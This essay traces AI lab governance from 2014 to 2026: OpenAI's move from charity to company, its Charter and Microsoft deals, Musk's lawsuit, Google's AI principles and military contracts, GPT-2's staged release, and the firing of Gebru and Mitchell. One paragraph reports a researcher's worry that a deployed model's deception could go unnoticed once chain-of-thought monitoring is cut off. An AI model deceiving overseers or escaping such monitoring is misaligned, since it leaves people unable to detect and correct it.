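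Events up to 2023 gave this view some support. In April of that year, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as an attempt to catch up with competitors. Hassabis had failed to win independence for DeepMind, but running the combined unit put him in charge of more of Google's AI than before. The merger also made DeepMind much harder to separate from Google.

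But outsiders cannot see trust between executives, and it lasts only as long as the executives keep their jobs and their interests align. The failures of 2014 to 2021 are weak evidence against governance structures in general, because Google could ignore or outlast the ones DeepMind's founders tried. The hospitals' contracts worked better because people outside Alphabet could enforce them.

The condition on weapons is a harder case for Hassabis. Google made its own public pledge about weapons in 2018 and dropped it in 2025. It has since agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons, according to *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a 2026 commentary that calls the outcome "a cautionary tale". Having a trusted founder inside the company did not prevent the agreement. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, tried to prevent it and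 failed, and he has resigned. Outsiders cannot tell whether Google broke the 2014 condition or found that it no longer applied without knowing its exact wording.

Hassabis still supports some outside rules. The same commentary discusses his proposal to govern frontier laboratories through a standards body within the US government, modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. This body would have the legal authority his safety board lacked, and it would also cover Google's competitors.

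In August 2026, Demis Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, saying he wanted time to "focus on the big picture" (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*). Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune they thought the laboratory was losing more of its independence, and one called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend" (*How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling*, 2026). Hassabis's successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, works at Google's headquarters in California, does not have the title of chief executive, and reports to Pichai.

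## 2016 to 2020: OpenAI turns from charity to company

OpenAI began as a nonprofit that meant to rival Google with donated money. By the end of 2020, most of its staff worked for a company with outside investors. That company ran its models on Microsoft's computers and had given Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3, its most capable language model. The founders set up the company because competing came to cost more than they could raise from donors. They also fell out with Elon Musk, the richest donor, over who would be in charge.

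### Why big clusters began to matter

In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Musk that large computing clusters mattered less than the ideas of top researchers. He had changed his mind by 12 June 2017, when he sent Musk an update now in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. A lab can use its processors to run many experiments at once or one big experiment quickly, and Sutskever thought 95 percent of progress came from the big, quick experiments. Large clusters had not helped with those until recently, which in his view was why "an academic lab could compete with Google".

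Suppose a model needs 800 days of work from a single processor, so a machine with eight processors can train it in 100 days. A company with 800 processors could once train a hundred such models at the same time, but each one still took 100 days. If all 800 processors can work on the same model without wasted effort, training it takes one day.

A month later Sutskever explained why speed mattered. He wrote that breakthroughs had usually come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of their ideas if training takes longer and build a bigger model if it takes less time. If he was right, a lab's best model depends on how much computing it can do in about ten days. In the example, that is 80 processor-days for the single machine and 8,000 for the company.

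He pointed to two recent results. Google had used about a hundred times the normal computing power to search for a better network design, a task that usually takes researchers a lot of time. Facebook had trained a large image model on 256 GPUs and got nearly the full benefit of each one. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) describes a more gradual change. From 2012 to 2014, most leading results used one to eight GPUs. Over the next two years, large ones used ten to a hundred, and adding more brought diminishing returns. New methods in 2016 and 2017 then greatly raised the number of GPUs that could be used effectively.

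Sutskever's estimates for July 2017 put OpenAI far behind:

| Laboratory | GPUs |
|---|---|
| Google Brain | About 100,000 |
| Facebook's AI lab | 15,000 to 20,000 |
| DeepMind | 50 per researcher, plus 5,000 rented from Google Brain for AlphaGo |
| OpenAI | 600 |

These are a competitor's guesses, but they would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion that Google Brain had far more GPUs than OpenAI. Sutskever wanted 5,000 GPUs as soon as possible, which would still have been a twentieth of Google Brain's supply. He estimated that they would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. Musk donated $38 million to OpenAI in its early days, according to *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026). Buying the GPUs and running them for a year would have used nearly half of that. Sutskever also expected hardware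 spending to grow exponentially every year after that.

In the same email, Sutskever predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years, so he was not a reliable forecaster in general. His view of hardware held up much better. It led him to want "an overwhelming hardware advantage" for OpenAI, perhaps through exclusive access to chips from a startup called Cerebras, even though OpenAI was founded to stop AI from being concentrated in a few hands.

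### The quarrel over control

By July 2017 the founders had begun planning a company. Greg Brockman suggested to Musk that OpenAI stay a nonprofit until the end of the year, become a for-profit AI and hardware business in 2018, and eventually become a government project. The founders could not agree on who would control the business.

Musk wanted more than half the shares. Brockman told Shivon Zilis, an adviser who carried messages between them, that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about a stake of 50 to 60 percent. On 13 September Musk proposed that he appoint four directors, while Sutskever, Brockman and Sam Altman held three seats between them. He said he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", because he hoped the board would grow to twelve or even sixteen people, which would reduce his four seats to a third or a quarter of the total.

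But Musk also wanted a rule that nobody could join the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed. On a board of seven, any two directors could therefore have kept a newcomer out. Musk's four directors could have used the rule to keep their majority, so he would have lost control only if he chose to give it up.

A week later Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He reminded them that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Sutskever and Brockman shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis could create such a dictatorship at DeepMind, but they thought it made no sense to respond by creating a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Musk had said he did not want to control the final AGI, but they had concluded from the negotiation that absolute control was extremely important to him.

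Musk had also told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because once the company was really on track to AGI, it would matter much more than any individual in it. DeepMind's founders, who were then asking Google for independence, had the same difficulty turning a threat to leave into control.

The letter was about Altman as well as Musk. The two people who wrote it did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to Altman, and they asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They also admitted that the prospect of valuable shares had stopped them from objecting sooner, which is good evidence for the founders' original belief that researchers with a financial stake might neglect safety.

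Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying, because otherwise he was "essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup". They told him they would keep the nonprofit. They had avoided giving one man control of the company, but OpenAI could no longer count on Musk to cover any shortfall in its funding, as he had promised.

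### Matching Google's spending

Brockman and Sutskever believed they could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, while Altman was confident only of tens of millions. The data centre they wanted would have cost about $100 million by itself. In January 2018 the founders considered selling a cryptocurrency token to the public. OpenAI's safety staff worried about the consequences, and Musk refused to support the plan because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility.

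On 31 January Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to lead AI work at Musk's car company, Tesla, sent Musk a short analysis of the problem. He wrote that DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, excluding computing, and might now be spending $500 million a year. Alphabet could pay for that with 2.5 percent of its 2016 profit of about $20 billion. OpenAI was "burning cash" and could not reach the same scale with its existing funding.

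Karpathy thought publishing research made things worse. Google could copy any idea in a paper almost immediately and run it on far more machines, so an open lab that could not compete might be helping Google "for free". This is a serious objection to OpenAI's original plan to spread power through openness.

A new company could attract investors, Karpathy continued, but building a product would distract the researchers, and the investors might push them in the wrong direction. He recommended attaching OpenAI to Tesla as its "cash cow". Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman as "exactly right". Karpathy and Musk both had an obvious interest in Tesla, but Karpathy was right that OpenAI needed a large company to pay its bills, and it later found a different one. Brockman still wanted to try to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, although he told Musk that the people he had spoken to were much keener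 to invest than to donate.

Musk left the board in February 2018. That December he told Sutskever and Brockman that OpenAI had no chance of being relevant compared with Google without a dramatic change. He said even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

In May 2018 OpenAI had made the same trend public in "AI and Compute", an analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. They estimated the training compute of well-known systems, aiming to be right within a factor of two or three. They either counted the arithmetic operations each system needed or worked from the number of chips and the training time, assuming that GPUs ran at about a third of full speed. From AlexNet in 2012 to DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero in 2017, the compute in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. At the pace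 of Moore's law, which doubles computing power about every two years, it would have grown sevenfold.

That pace did not last. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) analyzed 123 systems, compared with OpenAI's 15, and found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. They think a separate group of much larger models, all built by big companies, appeared in late 2015, and that the compute used to train these models then doubled more slowly, about every ten months. OpenAI had fitted a single trend to both groups, so the sudden appearance of the larger models looked like faster growth.

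For the period OpenAI studied, the larger dataset gives almost the same doubling time, 3.7 months, when all the models are taken together. Extending that trend would have been a mistake, because GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, took only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had three years earlier. Sevilla and colleagues are not confident that the two groups are distinct, and they had data on few very large models. More recently, growth has been faster again. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year, doubling every 5.2 months.

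Even a ten-month doubling time was bad news for a charity. It implies 64 times as much compute after five years. If the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two years, it would grow nearly sixfold over that period, and the largest training run would still cost about eleven times as much. With a 3.4-month doubling time, the cost would have grown more than 30,000-fold, which no company could have kept up for long.

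Developing new ideas still took little compute. The 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer used about fifteen times as much compute as AlexNet, an amount OpenAI classed as modest. But testing what a Transformer could do at the largest scale required a budget like Google's.

### The Charter

OpenAI set out its plans publicly in its Charter in April 2018, before it had any of this money. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and states that OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI would try to build AGI itself, but would also count the mission as fulfilled if its work helped others do so, which meant that in principle it could succeed without being the first to build AGI.

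In the Charter's section on broadly distributed benefits, OpenAI promises to use its influence over AGI for everyone's benefit, and not to help anyone use AI in ways that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". This mainly concerns what people do with AI. OpenAI would clearly break the promise if it helped a government use its models to end elections, but it is much less clear that it would do so by becoming extremely powerful itself or by giving one business partner special rights. The Charter does not define "unduly", so OpenAI decides what counts.

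In the same clause, OpenAI states that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must act in another person's interest, and that person can usually sue if the fiduciary fails. Humanity cannot sue OpenAI, but state attorneys general can take action against a charity that strays from its purpose, so the nonprofit's legal status gave this promise more force than its wording did. OpenAI also expected to need "substantial resources" and promised to minimise conflicts of interest, which is weaker than promising to avoid them.

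The Charter's clause on technical leadership commits OpenAI to staying "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", on the grounds that arguing for safety from outside would not be enough. This reasoning has some merit, since governments and other labs are more likely to listen to a leader. But the clause also obliges OpenAI to compete. In the simplest models of a race, an extra developer near the front makes everyone less careful, and the Charter does not explain why OpenAI's influence would outweigh that effect.

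OpenAI promised to work with other institutions and to publish most of its research for the time being. It said publicly that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce publication later. Sutskever had told Musk much the same in private in January 2016.

### The promise to stop and assist

The Charter's most unusual promise is that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. The two sides would work out the details in each case. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years.

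If rivals believed this, it could make a race safer. In the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a leading team cuts its precautions because it fears that a reckless competitor will overtake it. A leader that knew its closest competitor would stop could take its time. The benefit would be smaller in a field with many labs, because another lab would then become the closest competitor.

However, OpenAI alone decides whether a rival qualifies. In 2018 the obvious candidate was DeepMind, whose founders had made safety a condition of selling their company. But OpenAI's founders feared that Hassabis could become a dictator, and Brockman, echoing Musk, described the safety work at other institutions as a "fig leaf". The founders had started OpenAI because they distrusted DeepMind, so they were unlikely to certify that it shared their values.

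The trigger is also hard to observe. A rival's chance of building AGI within two years depends on secret research and on what counts as AGI. By the time the evidence was strong, OpenAI would probably have similar systems of its own, especially if it had kept its promise to stay on the cutting edge. Its staff could then honestly believe they would finish first, and the promise to help a rival applies only if OpenAI admits that the rival is ahead.

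No rival signed the Charter, so none could easily sue OpenAI for continuing to compete. An attorney general might try, but would have to rely on phrases such as "case-by-case" and "typical". Assisting a rival might also break antitrust law.

The promise had more practical value as permission for the board to stop. Directors of an ordinary company could expect its investors to sue if they handed its work to a competitor. From 2019, everyone who invested in OpenAI had to accept in writing that the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their money. Those terms would have protected the board if it had chosen to stop, although the Charter could not force it to.

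### A company with a ceiling on profits

In March, OpenAI (2019) announced a new company, OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company. OpenAI LP would take money from investors and give its staff shares in the profits, while the nonprofit's board controlled it. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected lower caps for later investors.

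A draft that Altman had sent Musk five days earlier explained the reasons more openly. It said that OpenAI had been unable to raise billions of dollars as a nonprofit, and that its leaders had considered an ordinary for-profit but feared this "would mean giving up our mission". The published version says only that no existing legal structure "strikes the right balance". It also omits the draft's mention of licensing technology as a possible source of income.

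The cap was very high. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, which would reach the cap only after returning $1 billion. Until then, the investor would have the same reasons as any other startup investor to want fast growth, so the cap would do little to relieve commercial pressure in the years before AGI. It was meant to prevent a few shareholders from keeping all the profits if a company with AGI earned more than any company in history.

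The board's rules dealt more directly with commercial pressure. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and only directors without one could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. In March 2019 the board had eight members, including Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. These eight people controlled the company, whose founders had earlier rejected a structure that would have let one man control it. The directors did not answer to shareholders, and the public had no say in choosing them.

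### Microsoft's money and its licence

OpenAI had used Microsoft's computers before. In September 2016 Microsoft offered it $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, on the condition that OpenAI try out Microsoft's tools and promote them to other developers. Musk wrote that the terms made him feel "nauseous". Microsoft dropped the publicity conditions and agreed that either side could end the arrangement at any time.

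OpenAI had much less freedom in the next deal. By late 2018 it was also renting computers from Google, the company it had set out to counter, and Altman was negotiating "to move our computing from Google to Microsoft". In July 2019, OpenAI announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion and become its exclusive cloud provider (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI would cover its costs by licensing some "pre-AGI technologies", and Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. Brockman explained that building its own product would have changed OpenAI's focus.

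The deal helped OpenAI compete with corporate labs that often did not have to pay market rates for computing (Fortune, 2019). It may also have reduced concentration among AI developers, since without it Google might have had no serious rival in large language models. But OpenAI now relied on a single supplier, one of the world's largest technology companies.

Microsoft built OpenAI a supercomputer in 2020, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-3. In September, Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" the model for use in its own products. In a statement the same day, OpenAI (2020) stressed that other developers could still use GPT-3 through its API, a service that lets their programs send text to the model over the internet and get text back. The statement did not include the word "exclusive". OpenAI had already received tens of thousands of applications for access.

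Keeping the weights private had a possible safety benefit, since OpenAI could cut off customers who misused the API. That does not explain why Microsoft should have rights that nobody else could buy. Microsoft described the arrangement as a way to democratise AI, and it did let many people use a model they could never have trained. But OpenAI set the terms, the model ran on Microsoft's machines, and either company could stop providing it. OpenAI's own board was responsible for judging whether this concentrated power "unduly".

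### The nonprofit's stake

Nearly all of the 2019 structure has since changed. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless it became a more conventional company without profit caps. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* says Altman had been planning to remove the nonprofit board's control altogether. The attorneys general of California and Delaware would not accept that, and OpenAI had to negotiate.

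In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the shares, and Microsoft held 27 percent. The remaining 74 percent is a share of ownership, although Gioino describes it as control that the nonprofit gave up. The foundation can still appoint and dismiss the company's directors, and its safety committee can block the release of a model.

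Whether the charity gains or loses financially from the exchange depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps had added up to $1 trillion. If OpenAI eventually paid out that much, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the 2019 rules, but would receive $260 billion from a 26 percent stake under the new ones. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the old rules, but would receive $2.6 trillion under the new ones. These figures are invented and leave out the foundation's rights to extra shares. The cap was designed for enormous success, and the public would now get much less in that case.

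At the end of 2025, the foundation held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more, or about $167 billion in total, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That makes it the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million in 2025. Its wealth also creates a new conflict of interest, because its safety committee could reduce that wealth by delaying an important model.

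In 2025, Microsoft lost its right of first refusal on supplying OpenAI's computing power, but OpenAI committed to spending $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud. The 2019 agreement had covered only technology from before AGI, but under the new terms Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology run until 2032 even if OpenAI builds AGI before then. In the negotiations, OpenAI gave up the original idea that AGI would belong to the nonprofit on behalf of humanity.

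### "Safely", the new principles and the old Charter

American charities have to describe their mission in their tax returns, and *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares OpenAI's descriptions from 2016 to 2024. In the first, OpenAI said it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way", but it deleted this in 2018. In 2022 it added "safely", so that the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity". In 2024 it cut the description to one sentence, which says that OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

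The removal of "safely" attracted a lot of attention, though the word had been there for only two years. Earlier returns had mentioned "safe AI technology" instead. The new sentence is almost identical to the mission in the 2018 Charter, which did not include "safely" either. Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, made a better argument than the headlines did. He wrote that if neither the foundation's mission nor the company's mentions safety, it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it. The 2025 agreements with the attorneys general partly address this concern, because they cover safety and officials can enforce them. The 2024 return also dropped OpenAI's claim to be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which had once been its main difference from Google.

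In April 2026, Altman promised in *Our principles* that OpenAI would resist AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few". He wrote that AI labs should not make all the key decisions, but did not propose how anyone else could make them. He also expected that OpenAI would sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further.

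The new document omits the promise to stop and assist a leading rival. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. OpenAI's leaders may see it that way, but they have not withdrawn the Charter, which was still on the company's website in June 2026 and still contained the promise. Altman wrote that OpenAI would be open about when, how and why its principles change, but he did not explain which document applies if the two differ. The new commitment is also weaker in one important way, because OpenAI can work with other AGI projects only if they are willing, whereas it could have kept the old promise by itself.

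### Musk's lawsuit

Musk complained to Altman in October 2022 that OpenAI's $20 billion valuation was "a bait and switch", and he sued in 2024. By the 2026 trial, his two claims were that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached a charitable trust by turning a charity he had funded into a business, with Microsoft's help, and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. He asked the court to return up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo the for-profit company.

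OpenAI's lawyers used the 2017 emails to argue that Musk had supported a for-profit as long as he could control it. Altman testified that the other founders had believed no single person should control AGI. The emails support him on that point, but they also record Sutskever and Brockman's doubts about Altman's motives. Those doubts resembled the concerns about his honesty that former directors described at the trial when discussing his brief dismissal in 2023.

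The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that on 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing. Their finding is understandable, since Altman had sent Musk the plan for the capped-profit company in March 2019, and Musk's only recorded request was that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in it.

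The jury therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. Musk said he would appeal, and complained that the judge had given people permission to loot charities if they could keep it quiet for a few years. He was a co-founder, former director and major donor who could afford any lawyer he wanted. Most of the people the Charter was supposed to benefit would have had even less chance of getting a court to hear them.

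## 2018 to 2021: Public pledges and the critics of corporate control

OpenAI's Charter was one of several public promises AI companies made in 2018 and 2019. Google promised to keep its AI out of weapons and appointed a council of outsiders to advise it. OpenAI promised to release a language model slowly enough to watch for misuse. No outside body could enforce these promises, but Google's employees could put pressure on the company, and for a while that worked.

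### Project Maven and Google's AI Principles

In September 2017 Google agreed to help the US Defense Department analyse drone footage with AI, under an 18-month contract for the Project Maven programme. The software could help the military target drone strikes (Castelino, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, 2018). Bloomberg reported that more than 4,000 employees signed a letter against the contract and at least a dozen resigned (*Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests*, 2018). On 1 June 2018 the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would let the contract lapse the following March.

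The letter, which appears in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018), also asked for a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". It warned that Maven would damage Google's ability to compete for talent, a serious threat when rivals were paying huge sums for a few researchers.

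Google published its AI Principles the same month. Google called them "concrete standards" and listed four kinds of AI it would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
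- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

This was less than the employees had asked for. Google said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue. Google alone decided what the words meant, and it could even have argued that Maven complied, since software that picks out objects in a video does not itself injure anyone.

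In 2018, Google dropped out of the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, saying the work might conflict with its AI principles, although it also lacked some of the government certifications it needed.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list, and Demis Hassabis co-wrote a post announcing the change. In *Responsible AI*, Google explained that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that countries were competing to lead in it, and that democracies should win. In the new text, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for international law (SiliconANGLE, 2025), and it now weighs whether benefits substantially outweigh risks.

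Hassabis later told an interviewer that "Nothing's changed about our principles", because they had always required weighing benefits against harms. He was partly right, since the 2018 text did include this test, but it applied only to harm in general, and the exclusions for weapons and surveillance had no exception for large benefits. A ban was also easier for outsiders to check, because they needed to know only what Google had built. To check the new test, they would need Google's own estimates of benefit and harm.

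### The 2026 Pentagon contract

Google signed a deal for classified military work at 4 p.m. on 27 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). That morning, more than 560 employees had published a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse such a deal. The contract reportedly lets the Pentagon use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". Under another clause, the AI "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons without proper human supervision.

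Lawyers who spoke to Nolan for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) thought this clause imposed no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Google also reportedly has no veto over lawful uses and must help adjust its safety filters if the government asks. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said that OpenAI's contract seemed to give some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance and that Google's did not.

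The public evidence for these terms is fairly thin. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that the phrase about lawful purposes came from one anonymous source. Google has confirmed that it amended its contract. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names Google among eight companies supplying AI for "lawful operational use", so the broad permission is well established, but the detailed clauses are less certain. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reports that The Intercept sued for the military's AI contracts and obtained more than 400 pages, but was still waiting for Google's classified-network agreement in September.

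The 2018 principles might not have forbidden the contract, because Google's Gemini is a general-purpose model whose principal purpose is not to injure people. But the old text also covered a technology's "implementation", so employees could at least have argued that using Gemini to select targets broke a written rule.

Another promise is harder to reconcile with the deal. In 2018 DeepMind, Hassabis and Google's Jeff Dean signed a public pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Alex Turner, the DeepMind researcher who resigned over the contract, argues in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that supplying unrestricted AI to a military that wants such weapons amounts to support. He says Google gave up its power to restrict what the military does and that this does not absolve it of responsibility, even if permitting a use is different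 from taking part in it.

Before the deal, Turner drafted a 25-page alternative. It proposed that a neutral auditor check whether people kept control over targeting, and that senior staff review defence contracts. Google could have overruled the reviewers, but it would have had to disclose this in a yearly report to its AI employees. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have refused these terms. Hassabis asked two senior policy staff to evaluate the draft, and Turner says they never gave him an answer.

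Turner also sees a risk from misaligned AI. Developers look for signs of deception partly by reading a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. He expects the military to run Gemini on secure machines that send nothing back to Google, and doubts that anyone in the military will have the training to do this monitoring. He is guessing about the arrangement, but a barrier like this seems likely because the military is unlikely to let Google read classified requests.

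Google's internal review can still stop a project. In February 2026 the company left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an ethics review, although it officially cited a lack of resources. A reviewer can recognise a drone swarm as a weapon, but when Google grants a general permission, it may never learn of a use it would want to refuse.

The employees had much less influence than in 2018. About a thousand had signed the letter by early May, a quarter as many as in 2018. Laura Nolan, who had resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened workers and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they had used to organise. Google could also point to competitors that had accepted similar terms, and to Anthropic, which the government labelled a "supply chain risk" after the company refused.

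Several people left instead. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who worked on electricity grids, resigned in October. She told the BBC that her contract forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life. Google replied that employees have safe channels for raising concerns, according to the BBC article quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). In November, Breese (2026) reported in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that Liguori had helped force Google to reverse its position on gagging former staff.

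### Nine days of outside advice

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council was supposed to advise the company on hard cases under the AI Principles, such as facial recognition. Walker (2019) named its eight members on 26 March 2019 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. They included the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson and William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state. The council was to meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of its discussions.

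The council could only have given advice. Google chose the members and could have ignored them, although a published summary might have made that embarrassing. The council was still more open than DeepMind's safety board, whose membership Google and DeepMind kept secret.

Within a week, one member had withdrawn and Google employees were petitioning against another, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, according to BloombergQuint's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*. The petitioners objected to her views on transgender people and immigrants. On 4 April Google dissolved the council and promised to find "different ways of getting outside opinions".

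The employees had a reasonable complaint about one appointment, which Google had made without consulting them. But as a result, Google lost its only outside advisers on AI ethics before they had met once. Staff pressure is more useful for stopping a company from doing something employees dislike than for building an institution that people with very different politics would all accept. A body that speaks for the public would need some members whom Google's employees dislike.

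### GPT-2 in four steps

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage of text fairly convincingly. OpenAI published a small version and withheld the largest, saying that people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abuse. OpenAI had said in its Charter that safety concerns would eventually reduce what it published, and GPT-2 was the first well-known case.

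By May the company had settled on a *staged release*, in which it would publish larger versions one at a time and look for misuse in between. Developers cannot recall a model's weights once others have downloaded them, so the order matters. OpenAI's *GPT-2* (2019) gives the sizes of the first three versions:

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
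| May | 355 million | 24% |
| August | 774 million | 52% |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

Meanwhile OpenAI gave research partners access to the full model. A Cornell team asked people to rate the credibility of its writing and got an average of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version. Releasing the full model therefore added little to the danger of fake news. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for their own ideologies. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence that anyone was misusing the released versions.

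OpenAI also built a detector that recognised text from the full model about 95 percent of the time, but most of the articles it flagged could still be human-written if GPT-2 text was rare. If 100 out of 10,000 articles came from GPT-2 and the detector classified 95 percent of each kind correctly, it would catch 95 of the GPT-2 articles but also wrongly flag 495 human-written ones. Only about one in six of the flagged articles would be from GPT-2.

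OpenAI kept its promise, although nobody could have forced it to. The promise did not bind anyone else. In August two graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. By November other groups had built larger models. OpenAI acknowledged this but kept to its schedule, to give other developers "a test case of a full staged release process".

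A few of them had already taken up the idea. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* mentions that AI21 Labs, an Israeli startup, released only a 345-million-parameter version of its own model, saying that this matched what others had made public. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI thought both the staged release and the research partnerships were worth repeating.

Critics complained in February that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger for publicity, and that researchers could not test its claims without the model. The later findings partly support them, since GPT-2 turned out not to be very dangerous. But OpenAI could not have been sure of that in advance, and finding out was worth a nine-month delay. The trial is less informative about a model that really is dangerous, because a company would need a reason to stop partway and a way to persuade its competitors to stop too.

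### Gebru, Mitchell and "Stochastic Parrots"

By 2020 some researchers were arguing that company promises mattered less than the companies' power over research. Their best-known case began at Google, where Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led the Ethical AI team. With the linguist Emily Bender and others, they wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on whether language models had become too big.

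"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued that large language models use a lot of energy and learn from web text that is too vast for anyone to check and that over-represents the people who dominate the internet. It also warned that readers mistake fluent writing for understanding. A "stochastic parrot" is a system that strings together likely sequences of words without reference to their meaning. Google had recently started using a language model in its search engine, so the criticism applied to its own product.

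In November 2020 a Google manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of the Google employees. She asked who had objected and on what grounds, and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google did not meet her conditions. She also sent colleagues an email criticising how Google treated women and minority staff. On 2 December Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

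Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the team had allowed one day for internal review when the rules required two weeks, and that the paper ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru's colleagues replied that Google often approved papers at short notice. They added that judging how well a paper covers earlier research was a job for the conference's reviewers, who accepted this one.

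Dean's criticism that the paper was missing references may have been fair, but it does not explain why Google wanted the paper withdrawn, since authors can add references quickly. About 2,700 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Pichai apologised that the episode had made some staff doubt their place at Google, but he did not say the company had been wrong about Gebru.

Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell had been using a script to search her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Both accounts can be true, because a company can have a sensible rule against copying files and also welcome a reason to use it against a critic.

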